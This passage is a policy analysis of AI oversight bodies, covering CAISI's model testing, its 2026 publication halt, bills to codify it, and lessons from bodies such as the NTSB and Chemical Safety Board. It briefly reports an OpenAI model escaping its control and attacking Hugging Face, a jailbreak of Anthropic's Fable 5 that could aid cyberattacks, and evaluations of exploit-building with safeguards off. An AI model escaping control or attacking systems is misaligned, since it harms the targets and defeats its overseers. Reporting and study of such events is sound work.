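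Combining the jobs also affects what happens when the holder leaves. At the health department, the acting CIO took over both titles from his predecessor, so the AI role did not fall vacant. At Housing, as at Homeland Security, it is unclear whether the new CIO also took the AI title. Keeping the AI post separate does not guarantee a successor either. CISA's first chief AI officer, previously its senior adviser on AI, resigned in February 2025, and GovCIO Media's roster still shows no successor. The Justice Department, the only agency in Wang and colleagues' study to bring in an officer from outside government, also has no known successor to that officer.

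In an agency with a handful of high-impact AI uses, it probably makes sense for one official to hold the AI title alongside another. A department with hundreds of systems that affect patients or benefits needs people who work on AI full time, but whether its chief AI officer does so matters less. A CIO with the AI title and six full-time reviewers could block a bad system, which would be difficult for a dedicated officer with $270,000 and no say over contracts.

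### Australia's two posts

Australia reached a similar position by adding a second official. From September 2024, its Digital Transformation Agency required most federal agencies to name an "accountable official" for AI within 90 days and to publish a statement on their AI use within six months. These officials had to put the policy into practice and report new high-risk uses to central government. In November 2025, the government's AI plan for the public service added chief AI officers across agencies to lead adoption.

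The United States and Australia both made officials responsible for managing AI risk before pushing for adoption. The United States then rewrote the duties of a single post, while Australia kept its first post and added a second. An Australian agency can therefore have one official who wants to use a system and another who is accountable for it, though small agencies are likely to give both roles to the same person.

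Both Australian posts rest on government policy rather than statute, so a new government could remove them as easily as OMB could remove the American ones. The American officers have already been through a change of party. The Australian posts have not yet, since the same Labor government created both.

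## Government bodies that test AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release and judge the results themselves. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public body that can check part of that work. CAISI, the American one, has operated since 2023 under two presidents and has had three names. It still exists, but in 2026 it lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

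### What a test involves

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of this work. Z.ai, a Chinese company, lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers it controlled and gave it sets of tasks with checkable answers. One set, ExploitBench, consists of 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code and its fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI checks for 16 attack capabilities, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent of the possible total, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

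CAISI puts many such tests on one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one has odds of 10 to 1 and succeeds about 91 percent of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

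Testers need the companies' help to test the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and use filters to block dangerous requests. CAISI tested versions with those filters switched off, because testers learn little from a refusal about what a model could do. These versions are not public, and no law requires companies to give them to CAISI.

Testing also requires highly paid staff. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money, points out that a model's performance depends on the software around it, so testers have to try many set-ups. They then have to read long records of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or found the answer by brute force. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the $10 million that Congress gives CAISI each year would pay for 28 people and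 leave almost nothing for computing.

### CAISI and its British and European counterparts

| | US CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce secretary's decision | Ministers' decision | Commission decision, with tasks from the AI Act |
| Yearly money | $10 million, plus a loan for 2025–26 | About $80–90 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than three times CAISI's | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
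| Access to models | Companies volunteer it | Companies volunteer it | The Commission can demand it |
| Publication | White House officials stopped it in June 2026 | Publishes, within its agreements with companies | Must protect trade secrets |
| Power to compel | None | None | Can demand information, restrict a model and fine its maker |

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets differ because they count CAISI's funding differently. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's budget at almost six times CAISI's. It counts $15 million for CAISI in 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the ratio at about eight, counting only the money from Congress. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The loan covered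 fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so CAISI's total will have fallen by about a third since October unless other funding has replaced it.

The UK institute has no more legal power than CAISI. It grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and it belongs to the science department. Labour kept it after taking office in July 2024, so it too has survived a change of party without a statute. Its advantages are money and connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British networks. The connections depend on individuals, and the next prime minister may want a different adviser, but a staff and budget of that size would take longer to disperse.

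The EU AI Office has legal powers that neither of the others has. Under the EU AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the office. The Commission can first demand documents from a company. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the model may pose a risk across the EU, the office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and the Commission can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then ask the company to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

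The European Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, whereas a company that refuses CAISI risks the US government's displeasure. The power to fine dates only from August 2026, so there has been little time to judge its effect. The EU AI Office is also part of the Commission, whose political leaders take the formal decisions.

Part of CAISI's job is to oppose rules like Europe's. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI is also meant to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess rival countries' models.

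### How CAISI survived and what it lost

Judging by the statistics on older agencies, CAISI ought to be at risk of being shut down, because it is young and small, has no statute establishing it, and has outlasted the administration that created it.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation survived the change of party by being useful to the new government. In November 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it launched a taskforce that brought national security agencies together to test AI models. NIST (2024) presented the taskforce as part of a whole-of-government approach to safety. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name and directed the center towards national security and foreign competition. It then published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025. NIST's later account of Kimi K2 Thinking rated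 that model below even older American ones on cyber and software tasks. Trump's AI action plan gave the center 17 tasks.

Two sources familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in summer 2026 that its testing and research had continued much as before. Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety at the time. The renaming therefore shifted the center's emphasis, a far smaller change than turning the US Digital Service into the DOGE Service. But Congress provided no new money for the center's new tasks, giving it $10 million in each of three consecutive years.

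In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct its AI testing body, then replaced him with Chris Fall. Transformer reported that the White House had removed Burns four days into the job, while *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell 2026) reported that he was still going through the hiring process. Both could be true, since he was in his first week. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The department thanked Burns and did not give that reason.

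In May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which seemed to strengthen the center because more of the leading developers would let it test their models. That same month, the Commerce Department removed the section describing the agreements from its website without explanation.

Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of the center's parent agency, NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the center as reporting directly to the NIST director, so on paper Raman now holds both positions in that reporting line. The same page, updated on 30 September, lists six teams, none of which is hiring.

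In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent head, that staff had left, and that a White House office had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or bury findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and money.

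A testing body gains from reporting to the White House only if somebody there wants to act on its results. The Delivery Unit in London had no power except its closeness to Tony Blair, who used its figures to question ministers who had fallen behind. An informal arrangement gives a testing body's staff no claim on anyone's time and makes responsibility harder to trace. If a finding disappears, Congress will not know whether to question Raman, Lutnick or an unnamed aide.

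CAISI has lost ground on leadership, funding and published output, which are signs of whether an office still functions. Its staff is also smaller, though it is unclear by how much. But it still tests models and companies still cooperate with it, so it resembles CISA, the weakened cyber defence agency, more than the pandemic office that stood empty for a year.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order on advanced AI. Under it, companies may give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA must build a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI had been the government's main tester, but the order put others in charge of these measurements.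 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal story, reported that some officials thought the administration was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

A week after the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

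The Journal linked the decision to fears that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A criminal could learn from a detailed report which model is best at breaking into browsers and which requests get past its safeguards. It also makes little sense for one office to publish such measurements if the government is about to classify similar ones. Officials never made this argument publicly. The White House told the Journal only that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI agenda.

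In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), released at the end of June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepted that the NSA should handle the most sensitive questions but asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible. He argued mainly that publishing tests helps other researchers and warns American businesses away from insecure Chinese models.

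CAISI can also publish a score without the method that produced it, or report how well a model's safeguards work without including the requests that got past them.

On 17 July, more than a month after the halt, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026), also listed under news on the center's own page. But the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why.

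Most likely, the pause never covered Chinese models, or officials made an exception for them. A report that a Chinese company trails its American rivals suits the administration, and anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the assessment revealed nothing about a company's private product. Officials might also have relaxed the pause after Budd's letter, but then new reports on American models should have followed, and the November story suggests they did not.

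The GLM-5.2 report weakens the security argument because it also includes hacking scores for three American models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tested with their outer filters off. Whoever cleared the report did not think those scores were too dangerous to publish. CAISI no longer publishes reports devoted to an American model and its weaknesses, but such reports were already scarce. In late 2024 the center and its British counterpart jointly published their tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Since the center was renamed, its best-known reports have been about Chinese models. The order may therefore have changed less than the headlines implied.

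The government has also withheld information about its new testing arrangements. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later, the national cyber director's office declined to hand over key documents about the framework, although the government had reached an agreement in September with a nonprofit that sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

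### Who decided in June 2026

Within days of the pause, the government made its most forceful intervention yet in the release of AI models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. On 12 June the government barred foreigners from using it, through a directive under export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that Anthropic then disabled the model. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the reason was a jailbreak that could help with cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the same month the government limited and delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

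A government might be expected to base these decisions on its testers' findings. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. He then held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer describes the outcome as the result of a struggle among people with access to Trump, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while an official at the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to the industry.

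CAISI's own department, Commerce, had the legal power to restrict the model. Commerce administers export controls through an under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, who took part in the White House's first discussions. CAISI sits elsewhere in the department, under NIST. No rule required the officials who could restrict the model to consult the staff who could measure its danger.

CAISI may still have contributed. The restrictions ended after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, and someone with technical knowledge presumably had to judge whether the fix worked. CAISI was an obvious choice, though there is no public report that it made that judgment. Its testing may also have alerted officials to the problem. If so, CAISI influenced their concerns but had little say in their response.

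Transformer's account rests largely on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and its main funder, the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, supports work on AI safety. Still, its basic picture, in which departments and aides listened to whoever could reach the president, fits the record on coordinating offices that had no power to make departments act.

### Flaws found in company models

When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests run on the model and the risks found. According to Transformer, the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none.

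The comparison covers only two documents, and the companies chose what to put in them. CAISI may have reported flaws privately or passed them to the intelligence agencies. In September 2025, OpenAI publicly credited CAISI with finding security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which OpenAI fixed within a business day. So the center has the skill to find such flaws, and the gap in 2026 may come from having fewer people, new leadership every few months and an order to keep quiet.

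The British institute also has a less visible influence through its software. CAISI, the American government's tester, ran several of the GLM-5.2 tests with Inspect, which the UK institute wrote and gives away. CAISI uses British tools to measure both American and Chinese models, and this cooperation does not depend on what either government's leaders think of the other's policy.

The institutes can get flaws fixed without legal power, because a company that learns of a weakness in its safeguards before release has strong reason to fix it. It has much less reason to accept a finding that the model should not be released at all, and neither institute can force it to.

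### Bills to codify and fund CAISI

| Bill | What it would do | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Puts CAISI into law with $20 million a year | House Science Committee approved it, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Puts CAISI into law with $100 million and has it license auditors | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Sets national rules for developers of the most capable models | With House committees since July 2026 |

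Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is behind all three. The committee approved the first unanimously on 25 June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). He offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise the yearly sum to $100 million. House rules kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee, according to Transformer. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

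The $20 million would be an authorisation, which permits the spending but provides no money until Congress passes an appropriations bill. It is also less than the $27 million Trump requested for fiscal 2027. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in the action plan would need $84 million. Trump's request is close to the lower estimate. The higher one probably reflects a generous plan, since IFP supports a bigger CAISI.

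The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) contains several clauses that would have mattered that month. The bill would give the director a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. A seat in formal meetings would help, though Bessent and Wiles did not need one. The Commerce secretary could also hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's.

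The bill would do less for publication. The director "may" publish an assessment when he thinks it appropriate, but the secretary appoints him through the head of NIST, and nothing in the text protects him from dismissal. CAISI would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had provided, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer. These protections would probably make companies more willing to cooperate, but they would also make it easier to report on a Chinese model, which CAISI can download without asking, than on an unreleased American one. The bill would give a legal basis to the difference that the GLM-5.2 report exposed.

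The bill would establish CAISI in law for five years and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the law would expire early in 2032, months before the center's authorised funding ends. Independent federal agencies with an expiry date have tended to end sooner than those without one, but a later Commerce secretary could keep CAISI going without the statute, as secretaries do now.

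The draft Great American AI Act would go further. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish safety reports before release and report accidents to CAISI. They would also have to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Auditors could not force a company to follow their advice. The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST to another part of the Commerce Department. The audit requirement would give CAISI leverage over developers that it has always lacked, because a developer without a licensed auditor would be breaking the law. It would also expose CAISI to the opposition regulators face, and parts of the industry have already objected to the audits.

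The draft stalled over another provision, which would override many state AI laws and which most Democrats thought too broad. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then took parts of the draft forward separately, including the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By late August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking to add rules on containing models and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two committees in July.

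Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State department, arguing that the Commerce Department exists to promote growth and that safety work may conflict with that goal. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with national security secrets. A center inside a defense or weapons agency would be better protected from industry complaints, but it would probably publish even less, and it would lose time and perhaps staff in the move.

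### The new Congress

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Democratic control may change little for the bill to codify CAISI, since nobody on the committee opposed it and the president's science adviser favours more money for the center. The authorised sum could well rise, because Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the $100 million amendment. The larger draft will be harder to pass in its present form, because Democrats disliked its override of state laws and will now decide what reaches the floor. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

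Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expects interest in CAISI to come in bursts when a new model frightens people or hurts someone, with long quiet periods in between. The Hugging Face attack led to calls for a vote within weeks, but no law had passed by autumn.

Congress has quicker ways to help CAISI than codifying it. An appropriations bill can raise the center's budget without settling its legal status, and $27 million would nearly triple its current funding. Congressional committees can also ask CAISI's acting head what the center found in the American models it tested after June, and a chair who gets no answer can issue a subpoena.

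## Structures that keep safety oversight going

Congress could subpoena CAISI's findings about an American model, but no law would require anyone to act on them. Safety oversight needs both the testing and some reason for others to act on the results. It also differs from coordination, because a coordinator succeeds when the defence and energy departments agree on a plan, while an overseer may have to tell both that the plan is unsafe.

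Coordination and oversight also call for opposite habits. An overseer has to pursue the problems he finds, but a coordinator who publishes an embarrassing finding about a department will get less help from it at the next meeting, so he has good reason to raise the problem quietly or let it drop.

### Promoting and policing

The conflict is sharper when officials have orders to speed up the work they check. Suppose an agency's head wants 20 new AI systems a year and asks her chief AI officer every month how many have launched. The officer also reviews each system for safety, which always delays the launch, but only one system in 50 has a serious fault.

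If the officer approves every system and stays two years, the median tenure for federal CIOs, 40 systems will launch. With a 2 percent chance of a serious fault in each, the chance that none has one is 0.98^40, or about 45 percent. If faults take a year to appear, only those in the first year's 20 systems can show up before the officer leaves, and the chance of seeing none rises to 67 percent. An honest officer under pressure could easily conclude that the reviews were a waste of time.

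The federal government has separated safety oversight from conflicting duties before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the licensing to a separate commission. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) mission. The Interior Department broke up its Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, because the service collected royalties from the oil companies whose rigs it inspected.

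American chief AI officers promote AI adoption and can also waive safety practices, a combination of roles that these reforms ended. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, recommends that Congress write the officers' network into law to speed adoption. This would protect their role in promoting AI from a change of president, but their role in overseeing safety would still depend on whichever memorandum was in force.

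Emil Michael's planned incident-reporting system has a similar problem. He works at the Pentagon, one of the government's biggest buyers of AI, so companies would be reporting their worst failures to a major customer.

### What distance costs

Ending the FAA's role in promoting aviation did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, more than twenty years later. The agency had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees, partly because they knew the design better than FAA staff did.

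Defenders of combined jobs cite cases like this to argue that an outside office hears about problems late and has too few engineers to challenge what it hears. They add that managers discount advice from people who never have to deliver anything. In their view, a CIO who both runs and checks an agency's systems has a conflict of interest but at least knows where the faults are.

The space shuttle *Columbia* is the best-documented test of this argument. The shuttle broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing during the flight, but managers never obtained them. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. The shuttle programme was responsible for cost and schedule as well as safety, paid for much of the safety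 staff's work, and could waive its own technical requirements. More than 3,000 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle had waivers, and NASA had not reviewed over a third of those waivers in ten years.

The accident board recommended keeping the job inside NASA, under a technical authority that would own the requirements and have sole power to waive them. Headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Its engineers could see the same data and attend the same meetings as the programme's engineers, so the proposal avoids much of the information problem.

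NASA set up an authority of this kind, and the shuttle then flew 22 more times without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the authority worked, because the shuttle had also flown 87 times without a loss between the *Challenger* disaster of 1986 and *Columbia*. More useful evidence comes from the period after *Challenger*, when a presidential commission called for a stronger, separate safety office and NASA created one. The office still existed in 2003, but by then much of the safety staff again depended on the programmes for money.

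An agency could copy the *Columbia* board's proposal cheaply by paying AI reviewers from its central budget and giving someone with no adoption target the power to waive safety practices. This arrangement would still depend on the agency's head to protect those people, and it would do nothing about the companies that build the models.

### Two boards that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It cannot write rules for airlines or fine them. Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s, so its members do not answer to the secretary whose agencies they criticise. Senator Mark Warner's office (2025) notes that no more than three of the five members can belong to one party.

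The law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate plane crashes, so its chair cannot skip an embarrassing one. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the secretary must tell the board in writing within 90 days whether he will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. He must include a timetable for what he accepts and reasons for what he refuses. A newer text of the same section requires the board to post each recommendation and reply in a free public database.

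How much this achieves is uncertain. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 1,436 investigative reports and 131 new recommendations. In it, the chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, acknowledges that the board's full impact is hard to measure because success means accidents that do not happen. The board's recommendations after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, had mixed results. The board issued urgent recommendations that March, and by its account the secretary acted on them immediately. It issued 50 more at the end of its investigation. Six months later, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the serious gaps were no closer to being fixed, though she credited Congress with significant steps.

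The record is worse on the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism center's analysis described in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). Some of the other 76 may be under way, but the duty to reply has not made the regulator act quickly. It does leave a public record of delay and refusal that Congress, reporters and victims' families can use.

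The board has also lost members and staff. The White House removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and the Senate confirmed a replacement while Brown's lawsuit was still open (Epstein 2026, *Another NTSB Board Member is Prematurely Dismissed*). In March 2026 the White House fired a second member, Todd Inman, a Republican, citing reports of alcohol use on the job, harassment of staff and missed meetings (Washington Examiner, *NTSB board member fired over reports of misconduct and misuse of resources*). Inman called the firing a political hit job, and it left the board short of members with more than 1,000 investigations open (Funk 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*). Staff numbers fell from 445 in fiscal 2024 to 416 in September 2025 (NTSB, *FY2027 Budget Submission*). Yet the number of reports rose by 18 percent in 2025, which shows that investigators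 can keep working for some time during political fights over board seats.

The Chemical Safety Board does similar work for chemical accidents, but its future is far less secure. Congress authorized it in 1990 and it opened in 1998. Trump's 2027 budget was his sixth attempt to end its funding, according to *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026). OMB argues that the board duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety regulator, and that its independence is unconstitutional. The board's staff reply that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters. When the dispute resurfaced in May 2026, they were at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, where a ruptured tank had killed 11 people.

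Congress has refused to close the board each time so far. In January 2026 it provided $14 million, in a package that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15 (Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026)). The package funded several agencies, so the votes overstate support for the board itself. The House's bill for 2027 would give the board $8 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* includes no funding, because the board has to follow the president's budget. The board was still working in mid-October, after the 2026 money was due to run out.

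The Chemical Safety Board's most useful defenders are the companies it investigates. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, has lobbied the White House and Congress to keep the board (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*). Unions support it too, and TribLive reports that companies tend to adopt the board's guidance even though it cannot enforce it. The board's explanation of an explosion at one plant is valuable to other plants, and it poses little threat to them because it cannot issue fines.

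Their support kept the board open but not fully working. In Trump's first term the White House appointed only one new member, and the backlog of investigations came to include accidents from 2016. The board did not clear it until December 2023. By May 2026 three of the five seats were empty again.

### Overseers that lost money, leaders or staff

The Office of Technology Assessment worked for Congress, so no president could dismiss its director. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, approved its studies. This protected it from presidents, but Congress stopped its funding in 1995. Supporters praised its reports, but lawmakers needed them less than budget estimates or legal advice. GAO, Congress's auditor, later took up some of the work. It began trying technology assessments in 2002 and formed a large science and technology team in 2019.

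Inspectors general audit departments from inside. They report to Congress twice a year as well as to the department's head, who cannot normally stop an audit. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, since Trump could have dismissed them again after giving notice.

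The inspectors general's offices kept working after the dismissals. The Veterans Affairs inspector general was among those dismissed, but the office still had its staff and its legal duty to report, and a year later it issued its critical report on the health service's AI chat tools. We can't tell from that one report how many others a new inspector general decided against.

The Pentagon's office for operational testing is a closer parallel to an AI testing body, because it judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after complaints that the services were testing their own purchases too gently. Its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests, whereas CAISI has much less power over models.

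In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from about 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that a review had found redundant work that no statute required and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The law still required reports on major weapons, but the office now had half the people to examine the tests, and a thin report would satisfy the law. The effect on weapons may take years to appear.

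### Six features and where each has failed

These histories suggest six features that might keep oversight going. Each has failed somewhere, and the list is a set of reasonable guesses because it draws on well-known American cases, not a representative sample.

The most promising structure is a legal duty on someone outside the office, because it gives others a reason to deal with the overseer whether or not they want to. The railway regulator's record shows the limits of a duty to answer. The Pentagon's rule is stronger because a weapon cannot proceed without the test report.

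Compulsory incident reports help an overseer decide where to look. The 1990 law required the Chemical Safety Board to make companies report accidents, but the board had still not written the rule when a judge ordered it to do so in 2019. For two decades it relied largely on news reports and other agencies to learn about accidents. A reporting duty should therefore take effect without the overseer having to write a rule first.

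A right to publish would have prevented CAISI's halt in June 2026, but published findings can be ignored. An explosion at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed a worker in April 2021. The Chemical Safety Board published its report and five recommendations in November 2023, then sent the company three letters and got no reply, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026). Meanwhile, the company pleaded guilty to a federal criminal charge over the incident. The law requires the EPA and the Labor Department, but not companies, to respond to the board's recommendations.

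A separate appropriation did not save the Office of Technology Assessment and made it easy for Congress to cut. Funding that bypasses Congress also carries risks. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings institutions it regulated, which could switch regulators by changing their charters. Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007, the year before its losses forced its sale. Congress abolished the office in 2010. Fees are safer when the companies that pay them cannot choose another regulator.

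Having more than one overseer helps only if different people control them. The inspectors general were spread across the government, yet one president removed about 17 of them at once. He could not remove Congress's auditor, because the president doesn't control that office.

Clients who depend on an office's work can defend it when its leaders cannot, as the chemical companies did. The Office of Technology Assessment's main clients were the chairs of congressional committees, and the 1994 election replaced nearly all of them.

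### How the AI units measure up

The table applies the six features to the main AI units with some role in oversight, based on their legal terms and their record so far. "Another overseer" means a body that could check some of the same systems if the unit stopped.

| Unit | Duty on others | Incident reports | Right to publish | Separate money | Another overseer | Dependent clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
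| US CAISI | No | No | No | Set by Congress, inside NIST | NSA, for hacking | Some agencies and developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | Partly | No | CAISI, EU office | Security agencies |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Scientific panel can raise alerts | Too early to tell |
| US chief AI officers | Yes, on their agencies | No | Inventories and waiver summaries | No | GAO, inspectors general | Few |
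| US Super Intelligence Force | No | Planned | No | No | CAISI | The president |
| New York's AI office | Yes | From January 2027 | Yearly summary | Yes, from fees | Attorney general | Too early to tell |

The EU and New York offices do best because laws give them power over companies. But they are largely untested, and neither has faced a leader who wanted it to stop.

The American federal units are weakest on duties, incident reports and publication, and Congress could supply all three. The bill to put CAISI into law would add little in these areas, because publication would remain optional and companies could still refuse testing.

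### Licensed auditors and a clearinghouse

Some proposals would move much of the checking out of government. Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would have to hire auditors licensed by CAISI. These auditors would keep their staff and skills when the president changed. But an auditor has a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

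The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Industry fees would fund the system. Developers could then no longer drop a strict auditor for a lenient one.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports the idea. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants that were legally required to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, regardless of the actual level. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied,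 and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so random assignment alone may not explain the results. Measuring chimney smoke is also far easier than judging whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

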